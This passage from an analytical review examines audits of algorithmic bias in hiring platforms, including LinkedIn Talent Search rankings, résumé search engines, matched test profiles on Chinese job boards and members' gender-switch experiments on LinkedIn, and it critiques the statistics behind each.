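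Akpinar and colleagues also studied a simpler model mathematically. One new member joins at a time and keeps getting suggestions until she makes exactly one connection. A suggestion succeeds with probability $p$ if the two people belong to the same group and $1-p$ if they don't. If $r$ is the minority's share of members, and each group appears in the suggestions in proportion to its size, the minority's long-run share of all connections is

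$$m = \frac{1}{2}\left[r + r\,\frac{rp}{rp + (1-r)(1-p)} + (1-r)\,\frac{r(1-p)}{r(1-p) + (1-r)p}\right]$$

The first term counts the minority newcomers themselves. The other two count the minority members with whom minority and majority newcomers connect. With $r = 0.35$ and $p = 0.8$, the share settles at 33.3% under equal exposure and at 32.5% when suggestions are in proportion to people's existing connections, as in the original model. The average majority network ends up 8% larger than the average minority network with equal exposure and 12% larger without it. Nobody in the model is more active than anyone else, so the gap that remains under equal exposure comes entirely from people's preference for their own group combined with the difference in group size.

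The platform can close this gap by skipping some suggestions, with probabilities that it keeps adjusting to the minority's current share of connections, so that the share of newcomers who connect with a minority member stays at 35%. This works in the simple model because both groups use suggestions equally. In the larger simulation they don't, so closing the gap would also require changing how often minority members see suggestions and act on them.

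The simulations are good evidence that such a gap can grow, but they cannot show how fast it grows on LinkedIn, because the researchers chose the strength of each effect. They also assumed that people with large networks keep adding connections, although someone with thousands may stop looking and wait for invitations. They did not model viewers who discriminate directly, and with such viewers, more exposure could harm the people it was meant to help.

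LinkedIn has tried one measure aimed at viewers, sending new members one or two notifications in their first week to encourage them to build a network. Saint-Jacques and colleagues report that average engagement rose and became more equal, because the notifications mainly helped people who might otherwise have left. They do not say whether men and women, or members of different races, benefited equally.

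## Outside audits that collect search rankings

Auditors outside LinkedIn cannot see its scores or logs. But anyone with a recruiter's account can run searches and record who appears and in what order, which is enough for a representation test. Behzad and colleagues did this for Talent Search, in what they believe is the first independent study of the tool. They posted the study in November 2025 and presented it at AAAI 2026, an artificial intelligence conference.

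### Searching LinkedIn as a recruiter

The researchers ran the audit without telling LinkedIn or asking its permission. They used Recruiter Lite, the cheaper version of Recruiter, which costs $170 a month after a free trial. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 different searches from New York and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. A script typed in each query, scrolled through the results and copied what LinkedIn displayed about each person. It never opened a profile, because LinkedIn adjusts later rankings based on what a recruiter clicks.

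Recruiter Lite shows names and details only for people within three steps of the account holder, meaning direct contacts, their contacts and the contacts of those contacts. The researchers estimate that this covers about 4.5 million people. Anyone further away appears in the list as "LinkedIn Member", and the auditors had to skip them.

Forty of the searches were plain job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, such as carpenter, paralegal or software developer, limited to the New York area. The researchers recorded the first 200 people for each title on five consecutive days. LinkedIn lets a Recruiter Lite user view at most 2,000 different candidates a day, and the researchers ran at most eight of these searches daily, so collecting these results took at least 25 days.

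The other 38 searches were narrower. The researchers took job advertisements from LinkedIn, had an OpenAI language model turn the requirements into a query, and edited the query until it returned no more than 1,000 people, the most Recruiter Lite lets a user scroll through. One search was for managers of web-interface engineers who mention accessibility or design systems. Because the auditors could see everyone these searches returned, they could compare the first page with the full pool. For the job-title searches, they had to use either the first 200 people or national employment statistics as the benchmark.

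### Women on the first page

In nearly every narrow search, women made up a smaller share of the 25 results on the first page than of the whole pool, while men mostly made up a larger share. Behzad and colleagues report that the gap had almost disappeared by places 75 to 100. Results for job-title searches were more mixed. Women were underrepresented among software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, and men were underrepresented among human resources managers and interior designers.

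The averages in the appendix give a better idea of the size of the gap. The researchers also put the same candidates in random order as a comparison. The figures are percentage points below the group's share of the pool:

| | Women, first 25 | Men, first 25 | Women, first 100 | Men, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job titles | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Narrow searches | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
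| Random order, all searches | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Both genders can fall short at once because hidden and unlabelled people take up some of the places. A ranking that ignored gender would leave each gender roughly three percentage points short, as random order does. Compared with this, women were about two points worse off in the first 25 places and men about two points better off. On average, that is one fewer woman for every two first pages. Individual searches varied far more, by about nine points either way.

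By rank 100, the job-title searches show no larger shortfall of women than a random ranking would, but in the narrow searches women are still about two points short. This does not fit the statement that the gap almost disappears. The charts behind that statement use a colour scale that runs to 80 points in each direction, so a five-point gap is nearly invisible.

DetGreedy, LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm, also allows an average close to half a woman per page, because men can take the places that rounding leaves free. We therefore cannot tell from the average alone whether the algorithm is running. The spread between searches is more informative, because DetGreedy should keep every list close to its target.

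### Comparing the lists with LinkedIn's benchmark

MinSkew measures that spread, since it records how far the worse-off gender falls below its target in each list. LinkedIn had reported an average of −0.011 for the first 100 places after re-ranking. Behzad and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 328 lists from 72 searches, allowing for differences between searches and from day to day:

| Places | Average MinSkew | Share of its target that the worse-off gender got |
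|---|---|---|
| First 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
| First 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
| First 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
| First 100 | −0.213 | 81% |

All four values are significantly below −0.011 (p < 0.001). The last is much closer to the −0.259 that LinkedIn measured before it introduced re-ranking than to the value it measured afterwards.

The comparison at 25 places is unfair to LinkedIn because the benchmark of −0.011 is for 100 places. With only 25 places, a perfectly balanced list often scores below that because of rounding. The comparison at 100 places avoids this problem and gives the same answer.

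Behzad and colleagues did work out a correction for whole numbers. For each group they take the target number of people, round it down and up, and calculate the skew in both cases. The smaller of the two, ignoring the sign, is the skew that no ranker could avoid. They subtract it from the size of the observed skew $S$ and keep the sign:

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \text{sign}(S)\,\left(|S| - S_{\text{unavoidable}}\right)$$

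Suppose women are 30% of the pool, so the target for a first page of 25 results is 7.5 women. Eight women would give a skew of 0.065 and seven would give −0.069, so the unavoidable part is 0.065, the smaller of the two in size. If the page has five women, the observed skew is ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.405, and the corrected value is −0.341. When the researchers applied this correction to their cleanest searches, women's skew near the top was still far below −0.011. According to the appendix, the significance tests use uncorrected values.

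Chance has a larger effect, which the correction does not remove. Random lists of 25 people from a large pool that is 42% women have an average MinSkew of about −0.19, and random lists of 100 average about −0.09. Chance could therefore account for around half of the MinSkew found at 25 places and somewhat less than half at 100.

Hidden people also lower MinSkew. If LinkedIn hides five of the first 100 people and the other 95 match the pool exactly, each gender has 95% of its target, and MinSkew is −0.05. The auditors seem to have counted hidden people this way, because the average skew was below zero for both men and women even in random order. Wrong gender labels lower MinSkew too. If a first page has exactly the ten women it should have and the auditor labels one of them a man, MinSkew falls from 0 to −0.105.

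A ranking made without regard to gender would therefore also fail this test. The result is fairly good evidence that the lists a Recruiter Lite user saw in 2025 were less tightly balanced than those in LinkedIn's 2018 experiment, because chance, hidden people and labels together don't easily explain the remaining difference at 100 places. But MinSkew doesn't distinguish a shortfall of women from a shortfall of men, so the result is much weaker evidence about whether LinkedIn disadvantages women. The comparison with random order is more useful for that question, and it suggests a small gap.

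### Which searches the findings rest on

To get reliable targets, the researchers chose 12 narrow searches in which LinkedIn hid no more than about 1% of the candidates. In these searches, women had the lower skew at every cut-off. But 11 of the 12 were for jobs in software, data, artificial intelligence research or app design, and the other was for business development managers who work with architecture and engineering firms.

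LinkedIn hid none of the first 200 software developers, but it hid 93 of the first 200 retail salespeople and 125 of the first 200 carpenters, probably because of who held the account. In a search for nurses and analysts who review medical claims, it hid 428 of 781 people. The researchers excluded searches with 15% or more hidden from most of their analysis, which also removed pharmacists, special education teachers and a search for primary school teachers. The remaining searches mostly cover professional and technical work, so the audit provides little evidence about shops, building sites or hospitals.

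Women are often the smaller group in these fields, which makes their skew look more extreme. If women are 20% of the pool, a first page of 25 results that matched the pool would include five women. If it includes four, women's skew is −0.22 and men's is 0.05. Behzad and colleagues found that women's skew ranged from about −1.5 to 1.5 and men's mostly between −0.4 and 0.4. Some of that difference comes from group size, although they found no correlation between a group's size and its skew.

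The third-degree limit can also distort the gender balance that auditors measure. Suppose LinkedIn balances a first page to ten women and 15 men, and three of the women are outside the account holder's network. The auditors see seven women among 22 people, which is 32% instead of 40%, although LinkedIn balanced the page as promised. Behzad and colleagues reply that a Recruiter Lite user cannot view or contact hidden people, so including them does not balance the list in practice. That is a good answer for Recruiter Lite users, but it does not help anyone judge the full product, where recruiters may see all 25 people.

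Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably adjusts its lists using demographic data, because the disparities shrink further down the lists. This inference is weak because six of the eight searches with the least hidden data returned fewer than 200 people, and in a pool of 111 people, the share of women in the first 100 places must approach their share of the pool. Suppose 44 of the 111 are women and only five of them are on the first page. Even if everyone in the last 11 places is a woman, the first 100 places contain 33 women, which is within seven percentage points of their share of the pool. In the job-title searches, the researchers also calculated the target share from the first 200 people, so the gap had to close by place 200, whatever LinkedIn did.

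A more direct check would test whether the number of women stays within one of its target at every place in the list, which DetGreedy guarantees. The skew also jumped and dipped at places 25, 50 and 75, where one page of results ends and the next begins, although the published algorithm treats those places like any others. Behzad and colleagues suspect that LinkedIn optimises something at the page breaks, which would mean the current system differs from the one in the 2019 paper.

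The audit also did not compare qualifications. The researchers collected each person's experience, education and skills, but their test compares only gender shares and treats everyone LinkedIn retrieved as equally suitable. An accurate ranking could therefore produce a shortfall of women on the first page if the men in a pool matched the query better on average, and the test would understate women's disadvantage if the women matched better.

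### Race

LinkedIn's 2019 paper did not cover race, and Behzad and colleagues describe their appendix as the first analysis of racial disparities in Talent Search. They could compare only white candidates with everyone else, using labels that differed from human annotators' labels 28% of the time. They therefore considered MinSkew too unreliable for race and relied mainly on differences in shares, although the appendix also lists average skews.

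The racial results were mixed. In the first 25 places of the narrow searches, people who were not white were under-represented by 4.1 points, compared with 2.1 in random order. By place 100 they were hardly short, while white candidates were 7.4 points short, compared with 3.8 in random order. The researchers found no consistent pattern among the searches with the fewest hidden people. When they used national employment figures as the target for the job titles, white candidates were under-represented in nearly every search, but this could be because New York's workforce is less white than the country's. The abstract's statement that minority groups were under-represented in the early places therefore fits the gender results better than the racial ones.

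Merging groups could also hide a serious disparity. If a candidate pool is 20% Asian and 10% Black, and the first page of results is 30% Asian with no Black candidates, the merged group still meets its 30% target.

### Turnover from day to day

A recruiter who runs the same search every morning wants to see new people, while a candidate would like to stay on the page until the recruiter gets round to her. Behzad and colleagues measured how the system balances these interests with a churn rate, the share of a group's members in the first $k$ places on one day who are no longer there on a later day:

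$$\text{Churn}_g(k) = \frac{\text{members of } g \text{ in the first } k \text{ on the first day but not on the later day}}{\text{members of } g \text{ in the first } k \text{ on the first day}}$$

If the first page has ten women and 15 men on Monday, and six of those women and ten of those men are still there on Tuesday, the churn rate is 40% for women and 33% for men. These are the averages that the researchers found for the first 25 places:

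| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Job titles, one day later | 39% | 34% |
| Job titles, four days later | 81% | 73% |
| Narrow searches, one day later | 45% | 38% |
| Narrow searches, four days later | 71% | 66% |

Shuffling the lists at random gives about 89% for both genders, even after one day, so the real rankings are far more stable than random ones. Still, most of the first page has changed within four days.

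In a model of 48 searches that adjusts for the number of days elapsed, women's churn rate was 7.1 points higher than men's in the first 25 places (p = 0.001) and 3.7 points higher in the first 50 (p = 0.006). There was no gap in the first 75 or 100. The paper's main text reports a gap of about seven points for both the first 25 and the first 50, but the model supports that figure only for the first 25. Churn rates did not differ significantly between white candidates and others.

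The finding on turnover is more convincing than the one on shares, because hidden people and errors in the target affect it less. Its effect on women is less clear. If people kept leaving the first page of a job-title search at the one-day rate, a woman would stay there for about 2.5 days and a man for 2.9, so she would have less time to be noticed by recruiters. But if women's share of the page stays the same, faster turnover also means that a recruiter who searches every day would see more different women than if women stayed as long as men do.

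The auditors could not tell why anyone left the first page. Some people may have taken a job, and Recruiter Lite does not show whether a member is open to offers. Women may also tend to rank lower on the first page, where a small change in score is enough to push someone onto the second. In that case, the turnover gap would result from the gap in rank and would not be a separate problem.

### Résumé search in 2018

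The method predates the LinkedIn audit. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied the tools recruiters use to search for candidates on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Auditing for Bias in Resume Search Engines*, they ran searches for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and collected data on 855,000 candidates.

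Unlike the LinkedIn auditors, they compared men and women with similar résumés. They predicted each person's place from how well the job title and skills matched the query, education, experience, how recently the person had changed the résumé, and several other details that differed by site. They then added the probability that the person was a man, which they inferred from the first name. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the place to base 2, a coefficient of −1 would mean that being a man halves one's place number, for example from 50th to 25th. The coefficients for the first 100 places were much smaller:

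| Site | Coefficient for being a man | Place of a man whose résumé is like that of a woman in 50th |
|---|---|---|
| Indeed | −0.042 | 48.6 |
| Monster | −0.028 | 49.0 |
| CareerBuilder | −0.071 | 47.6 |

A man ranked one or two places higher than a similar woman around the middle of the first 100 results, and less than one place higher near the top. By comparison, the coefficient on Indeed for the freshest résumés versus the oldest was −2.05, enough to move someone up from 40th place to about tenth.

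Chen and colleagues checked the result by comparing matched men and women. Hardly any had identical details, so the researchers sorted experience and résumé age into bands, such as five to eight years, and compared people in the same bands who had come up for the same job in the same city. Among matched people in the first 100 places, men ranked an average of 1.3 places higher on Indeed, 1.8 on Monster and 0.4 on CareerBuilder. The researchers fitted 12 models, one for each combination of site, search depth (the first 100 or 1,000 places) and candidate group (matched or unmatched). Men had the advantage in all 12, and it was statistically significant in 11.

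Matching changes the results most on CareerBuilder. Among the first 1,000 results there, the average rank was 210 for men and 248 for women before matching, and 290 and 291 after. The unmatched comparison combines searches for different jobs, whose lists had different lengths, so it is weak evidence about the ranking itself.

The controls can also hide a disadvantage. If women describe the same work in words that match recruiters' queries less often, the model attributes their lower ranks to a poorer match rather than to gender. The 2018 coefficients are therefore best read as the part of the gap that visible differences between résumés do not explain. The LinkedIn audit has the opposite weakness, because its gap includes differences in qualifications. Neither audit measures how much lower a woman ranks than an equally capable man.

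The abstract also reports that, in controlled experiments, none of the three sites used a candidate's inferred gender directly as a ranking factor. The small remaining advantage for men must then come from something related to gender that the researchers did not fully account for.

*Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) uses results from one of these sites to show how much an audit's findings depend on how far recruiters read. If a list has a woman first, then four men, four women and a man, a recruiter who opens only the first profile sees 100% women, one who reads five sees 20%, and one who reads all ten sees 50%. Counting each group's members in the first 25 places, as the LinkedIn auditors did, assumes that the recruiter gives all 25 the same attention and the 26th none.

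The 2019 test checks whether a list would give each gender its share under at least one pattern of attention. Of 412 lists with at least 100 people, about 92% passed, some 6% seemed to disadvantage women whatever the recruiter did, and 3% disadvantaged men. With a looser threshold, all passed. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the test assumes the attention pattern most favourable to each list. When Sapiezynski and colleagues instead fixed the pattern, with recruiters reading between 10% and 50% of the results on average, lists disadvantaged women more often than men in every case. They presented this as a demonstration of their method and did not accuse the site of bias.

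These results describe the sites as they were in 2018 or earlier. In 2021, Monster told MIT Technology Review that it used behavioural data in its job recommendations but, unlike LinkedIn, did not correct them for bias. It tried to attract users from diverse backgrounds and relied on employers to report whether it had sent them a representative mix of candidates. Employers are poorly placed to judge this because they never see the people Monster left out. CareerBuilder said it concentrated on the wording of job advertisements, since fewer women apply when an employer asks for a "rockstar".

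### Getting the data

Behzad and colleagues used Recruiter Lite because they could not get the full version, which LinkedIn sells only to well-established companies, after a meeting with a representative, for many thousands of dollars per recruiter each year. They also wanted to invent candidates and change one detail at a time, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks made this difficult, and they had ethical doubts about putting fake people into a real system.

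LinkedIn's user agreement forbids automated copying and false identities. In the United States, breaking such terms is probably not a crime. Christo Wilson, one of the 2018 auditors, helped bring *Sandvig v. Barr* in order to test job sites with fake accounts. In 2020, a federal judge held in that case that violating a website's terms does not by itself breach the federal law against computer hacking. A company can still close an auditor's account or sue for breach of contract. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court held in 2022 that collecting public profiles probably did not break the hacking law, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken the user agreement. Talent Search results require a login and a subscription, so auditors who copy them have less protection than hiQ had.

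Behzad and colleagues ask LinkedIn for four things:

- direct access to Talent Search through a programming interface, without the limits of a personal account or a subscription
- documentation of the ranking and re-ranking methods now in use, which might explain the jumps at the page breaks
- group labels in a form that protects privacy, or at least the demographic mix of members by state or metropolitan area
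- test accounts that real recruiters never see and that researchers can find with a special key

The first would remove the largest weakness of their audit, the hidden candidates. The last would let outsiders use test accounts to check whether changing only a person's gender changes their place in the ranking. But a new test account has no history of applying for jobs or answering recruiters, so it could not reveal a gap that arises from members' behaviour, as the gap found by LinkedIn's own engineers did. None of the four would provide recruiters' responses, so only LinkedIn could run an outcome test.

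The European Commission designated LinkedIn a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act in April 2023 because it had more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Article 40 of the act requires such platforms to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public on the site. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data, which could in principle include scores, impressions and recruiters' messages.

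Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks in the European Union, which under the act include harm to the right to non-discrimination. An audit of searches in New York might not qualify. LinkedIn can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, and it may consider its scoring formula a trade secret. The act gives access only to data LinkedIn already has, so a European researcher who wanted to study race would still need a way to label the candidates.

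## Matched test profiles on job boards

The auditors who collected search rankings studied real people, so they had to guess each person's gender and could only partly compare qualifications. Matched profiles avoid both problems. The auditor creates profiles for a fictional man and woman who are otherwise identical, publishes them on a job board at the same moment, and records which jobs the board recommends to each.

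Economists developed this design to test employers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces it to a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with made-up résumés under typically white or typically Black names and compared how often employers called back. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), researchers sent randomly generated résumés to 9,220 openings in fields such as banking, insurance and marketing. But these experiments begin when an application arrives, so they can't show which vacancies a person heard about.

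### 1,120 pairs of invented job seekers

Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, tested that earlier step on China's four largest job boards, which together have more than 100 million active job seekers a month. They do not name the boards. On each board they chose 35 job types, each a narrow combination of industry and occupation, such as software engineer in the computer software industry. Some are dominated by men and others by women, and the job types range in seniority from sales representative to sales director.

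For each job type, the researchers created two pairs of fictitious job seekers in each of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou. Each pair was a man and a woman. One pair had graduated in 2017 and had three years of experience, and the other had graduated in 2007 and had 13. This produced 280 pairs on each of the four boards, or 1,120 pairs (2,240 profiles) in total. All four boards require new users to choose "male" or "female", and the two profiles in a pair differed only in that field and the name.

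The experiment ran in five rounds, two weeks apart:

1. In Round 0, both members of a pair published their profiles simultaneously. The researchers recorded up to 100 recommended jobs for each, mostly using the first 20 in their analysis, and logged off.
2. In Round 1, they noted how often recruiters had viewed each profile and recorded the top ten recommended jobs. Each profile applied to all ten. The researchers then refreshed the page and recorded the new top ten.
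3. They repeated these steps in Rounds 2 and 3.
4. In Round 4, they logged in once more to count recruiters' views.

Each profile applied to 30 jobs and supplied up to 80 recommendations. Between July 2020 and April 2021, the researchers collected 177,320 recommendations of 81,231 different advertisements. This was about 1% short of the plan, mainly because some boards blocked suspicious accounts and some links were dead. The losses were unrelated to gender. LinkedIn's identity checks had discouraged the Talent Search auditors from using test profiles.

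### How much the recommendations differed

Overall, the matching woman saw 87.6% of the advertisements that a man saw. On individual boards, the share of advertisements that only one of them saw ranged from 8% to 16%.

| Jobs shown to women, compared with those shown to men | Advertisements that only one of the pair saw | All advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.54% lower | 0.2% lower |
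| Experience requested | 7.19% less | 0.9% less |
| Share from firms with 1,000 or more employees | 2.67 points lower | 0.33 points lower |
| Stereotypically female content | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
| Stereotypically male content | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

The last column is the middle one multiplied by 0.124, the share of advertisements that only one profile in the pair saw. The gap is 3,118 yuan a year among those advertisements and about 390 yuan across the whole list. The requested level of education did not differ.

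The abstract of Zhang and Kuhn's *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* gave the gap in female content as 0.58 standard deviations in the 2024 version and gives it as 0.07 in the 2025 version. Both figures describe the same data, so a reader's impression depends on which one she sees. The smaller figure better measures how a woman's recommendations differ from a man's.

To measure stereotypes, the researchers found the 172 words and short phrases that appeared more than 100 times in the advertisements. Each got up to four points for femaleness, one for each outside source that linked it with women: a set of published word lists, an online survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a Chinese survey, and ChatGPT. They added up the points in each advertisement, so one that mentions "patient" (four points), "assist" (four) and "administrative" (three) scores 11.

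Advertisements that only women saw more often mentioned patience, carefulness, facial features and figure, but also maternity leave and eight-hour days. Those that only men saw more often mentioned leadership, working under pressure, commissions, overtime and night work. A high score for female content therefore doesn't always mean a worse job. The recommendations may suit a woman who wants regular hours, while a woman who wants to lead a team has to look harder for vacancies.

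Zhang and Kuhn point out that none of their profiles stated a preference about hours or travel, so the boards were in effect guessing those preferences from gender. They suggest asking job seekers what they want. That would serve women with differing preferences, though it relies on people filling in another form.

The 12.4% is weaker evidence than the gaps in pay and wording. Boards often spread applicants across similar vacancies, and they may handle two requests one after the other, so two men with identical profiles could also get different lists. In the later rounds, the researchers recorded only the top ten vacancies, so one ranked tenth for the man and 11th for the woman counted as shown only to him. They created no same-gender pairs, which would have shown how much lists differ when gender is the same. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) illustrates the need for this baseline.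 It found that a language model's job suggestions for a man and a woman overlapped about as much as two of its answers to the same request.

Random differences cancel out over many pairs, though, so they would not consistently steer women towards smaller firms. The gaps in the table therefore don't depend on the missing baseline.

### Separating three causes by timing

A board can base recommendations on what a profile contains, on how recruiters react to it, and on what its owner does. Zhang and Kuhn's timetable made these kinds of information available at different times:

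| Moment | Information about this job seeker | Advertisements in the top ten that only one of the pair saw | Gap in female content (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The profile | 9.7% | 0.04 |
| Two weeks later, before any application | The profile and recruiters' views of it | 12.2% | 0.07 |
| Six weeks after publication | The profile, recruiters' reactions and past applications | 17.6% | 0.10 |

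When a profile was published, nobody had looked at it and its owner had not clicked on anything. The jobs recommended to women already came from smaller firms, asked for less experience and contained more stereotypically female words. The pay gap at this stage was about three quarters as large as in the whole experiment, but it was not statistically significant.

The early gap shows that the boards used either the declared gender field or the name, because a recommender that ignored both would receive the same input for a pair's two profiles. The two profiles' lists might still differ by chance, but chance would favour the man in some pairs and the woman in others, so the average difference would be close to zero. Zhang and Kuhn think the name is unlikely to matter when the gender field is available and its use is legal.

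A job board could send women to smaller firms without an explicit rule to do so. It might compare the whole profile, including gender, with the text of each advertisement. It might instead find existing users who resemble the new one and recommend the jobs they applied to, or jobs from recruiters who responded well to them. The researchers classify all three methods as content matching because the new user's profile is the only information about her. But the last two also use the past behavior of other job seekers and recruiters, so the researchers' attribution of most of the bias to content matching doesn't rule out recruiters' preferences as its original source.

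Over the next two weeks the profiles were inactive, but recruiters could find and view them. The share of advertisements that appeared for only one profile in a pair rose from 9.7% to 12.2%, the largest increase between any two consecutive lists. Lists also differed more in pairs that recruiters viewed more often, with each view associated with about one extra differing advertisement per 1,000 recommendations. This suggests that the boards respond to recruiters' interest. Another possible explanation is that a field with many vacancies may both attract more recruiters and offer a wider choice of jobs to recommend, but the researchers tested for this and concluded that it could not explain the whole pattern.

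It is less certain that recruiters' reactions made the recommendations more stereotyped. The gap in female content grew during those two weeks, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The gap was larger after recruiters had viewed a pair more often, and this relationship came entirely from views of the woman's profile. Recruiters filling stereotypically female jobs may have looked at women's profiles more, and the boards may then have recommended those jobs to women.

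To isolate the effect of the job seekers' own actions, the researchers compared the lists just before each round of applications with those a few seconds after, which left recruiters almost no time to react. The lists diverged further, but the gap did not grow significantly for pay, female content or any of the other four characteristics. The researchers acknowledge that this test has little statistical power.

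From the first applications to the end of the study, the gap in female content grew significantly, from 0.07 to 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.009). Most of the growth came from the two boards with more highly skilled users. But recruiters were also reacting throughout those weeks, which may have contributed to the growth. In 2024 Zhang and Kuhn reported essentially no evidence that applying to recommended jobs widens the gap, but in the 2025 version they treat the growth as suggestive evidence that it does. The earlier reading seems better supported by the data.

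The 2025 version also concludes that content matching can account for essentially all the gaps. This is true of the advertisements that only one of the pair saw. At publication, the gap in female content among them was already 95% of its average over the whole experiment. Later information did little to make them more stereotyped. But by the end, these advertisements were almost twice as common in the top ten, so the gap in female content across a woman's whole list had more than doubled.

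### What the Chinese results leave open

Job boards in China may use gender explicitly. If a board has removed gender from its recommender, a new pair of male and female test profiles would probably get the same jobs on average, and the board would pass. It would pass even if the behaviour of real men and women on the site led to a gap, as it did at LinkedIn. The later rounds could not reveal such a gap either, because Zhang and Kuhn made their male and female profiles follow the same rule.

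Every job seeker in the experiment was looking for work in their current occupation, so it could not show whether boards steer women from engineering into administration. The job seekers had degrees, lived in four of China's richest cities and earned an average of 142,507 yuan a year, about twice the urban average. Their profiles contained only what the researchers had entered in the board's form, with the same wording for men and women, although real men and women may describe the same work differently.

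A 0.2% gap in advertised pay could grow if each job affects the next, but not just because a woman sees more advertisements. Suppose a woman changes jobs five times, each new employer bases her pay on her previous pay, and she loses 0.2% each time compared with an equally qualified man. She would end up about 1% behind. The gap in wording is more worrying because it more than doubled in six weeks. However, those job seekers applied to whatever was at the top, and a woman who ignored the stereotyped jobs might lead the board to recommend others.

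Zhang and Kuhn consider the inconvenience to recruiters negligible because machines make the recommendations. That would be a fair defence if the audit had stopped after publishing the profiles, but it also sent roughly 67,000 applications from fictitious people, and some recruiters tried to contact the supposed applicants. The first lists of recommendations provided the clearest evidence, so future auditors could get most of the benefit without sending applications.

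More recent auditors have given test accounts more varied behaviour. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model operates each account using a description of the person it should imitate, including gender, age, race, education and political views. This is probably more realistic than always choosing the top ten jobs. But if the model browses differently when it imitates women than when it imitates men, a difference in recommendations may come from the model's stereotypes as well as from the platform.

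### LinkedIn members who changed their gender

In 2025, many women on LinkedIn tried a similar experiment with their own accounts. They were interested in how many people saw their posts in the feed, which is a different feature from job recommendations or recruiter search. It began when two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, asked two men to publish the same content as they did. Gallop's post reached 801 people and one man's reached 10,408, although the two women had more than 150,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, according to Davis (2025), in *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?*

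In November, women began switching their profiles to male under the hashtag #WearthePants. Members reported results like these:

| Member | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy Ferguson | Male name for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% |
| Marilynn Joyner | Gender setting | Impressions up 238% within a day |
| "Michelle", a pseudonym | Name, gender setting and a more direct writing style | Impressions up 200% |
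| Cass Cooper | Gender setting | Visibility fell |
| Frank Dias | Switched from male to female | Engagement fell |

The figures come from Davis, Hinchliffe's *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (2025), and TechFinitive's *Minding the LinkedIn gender gap*. Cooper, who is Black, thought her visibility had dropped because LinkedIn was now treating her as a Black man.

Zhang and Kuhn could compare each woman with a matching man on the same day. These members compared their reach with their own previous week's, and nobody knows what it would have been if they had left the setting alone. An AFP reporter who tried the switch made the same comparison, according to Mathrubhumi. One participant, whose impressions more than doubled, told The Independent that her test was "in no way scientific".

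Reach on social media varies widely from week to week, and percentages exaggerate the rises. Suppose a member reaches 500 people in half of all weeks and 2,000 in the other half, at random. Going from 500 to 2,000 is a 300% rise, and going back is a 75% fall. These average to a rise of 112%, although the member's underlying reach hasn't changed. Timing adds to the problem, because several women changed the gender on their profiles after noticing that their reach had declined. A woman who does this after a 500 week can expect to reach 1,250 people the next week, a rise of 150%, even if LinkedIn ignores her gender.

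Many participants also changed more than one thing. Sifted's *What women 'bro-coding' their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe's tech industry* (2025) describes some adding words such as "drive" and "accelerate" to their profiles. When the name or photograph changes too, other members may react differently to an apparent man, and if they click more, a recommender that ranks posts by clicks will show the post to more people. The topic itself also attracted attention. Rachel Fairley changed her gender on International Men's Day, posted about it, and had 55 reposts within two hours. She told TechFinitive that people have to see a post before they can share it, but a popular subject can also get a post seen. Brandeis Marshall, a data ethics consultant, told Davis that some participants were posting for the first time in a long while, which might have led the algorithm to promote their posts.

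Taylor's test is harder to dismiss because she reported changing only the setting, which other members had no obvious way to notice. But the test still covers only one person, compared with herself.

LinkedIn replied on 20 November 2025, according to RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts*. Sakshi Jain, the company's head of responsible AI, wrote that its systems do not use age, race or gender to decide how visible posts are in the feed. LinkedIn had tested some of the members' comparisons and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced distribution. Social Media Today quotes her as adding that a snapshot of one's own posts "doesn't automatically imply unfair treatment or bias". The company told Davis that it uses demographic data only for testing, and that members were posting 15% more than a year before, which increased competition for attention.

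Jain was right about the snapshots. Her account of LinkedIn's own tests is harder to assess, because outsiders can't learn from "a number of these posts and comparisons" how many there were or how small a difference they could have detected. LinkedIn's denial also covers only the direct use of demographic information. Carol Kulik, a professor at the University of South Australia, accepted that LinkedIn had not designed the algorithm to suppress any group, but she asked whether it would be sensitive to gendered language and answered, "Of course it is!" (Business Report, 2025). If she is right, changing the gender setting would do nothing, while adopting a stereotypically male style could increase a woman's reach. "Michelle" reached a similar conclusion about her own results, but she had changed her name, gender and style together, so her results can't separate their effects.

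A small controlled test would have been enough if the effect were as large as the members believed. Suppose a member's reach typically doubles or halves from one week to the next. With 32 women, a random half of whom switched while the others left their profiles alone, the test would probably have detected a doubling. Detecting a 20% effect would have taken about 230 women in each half.

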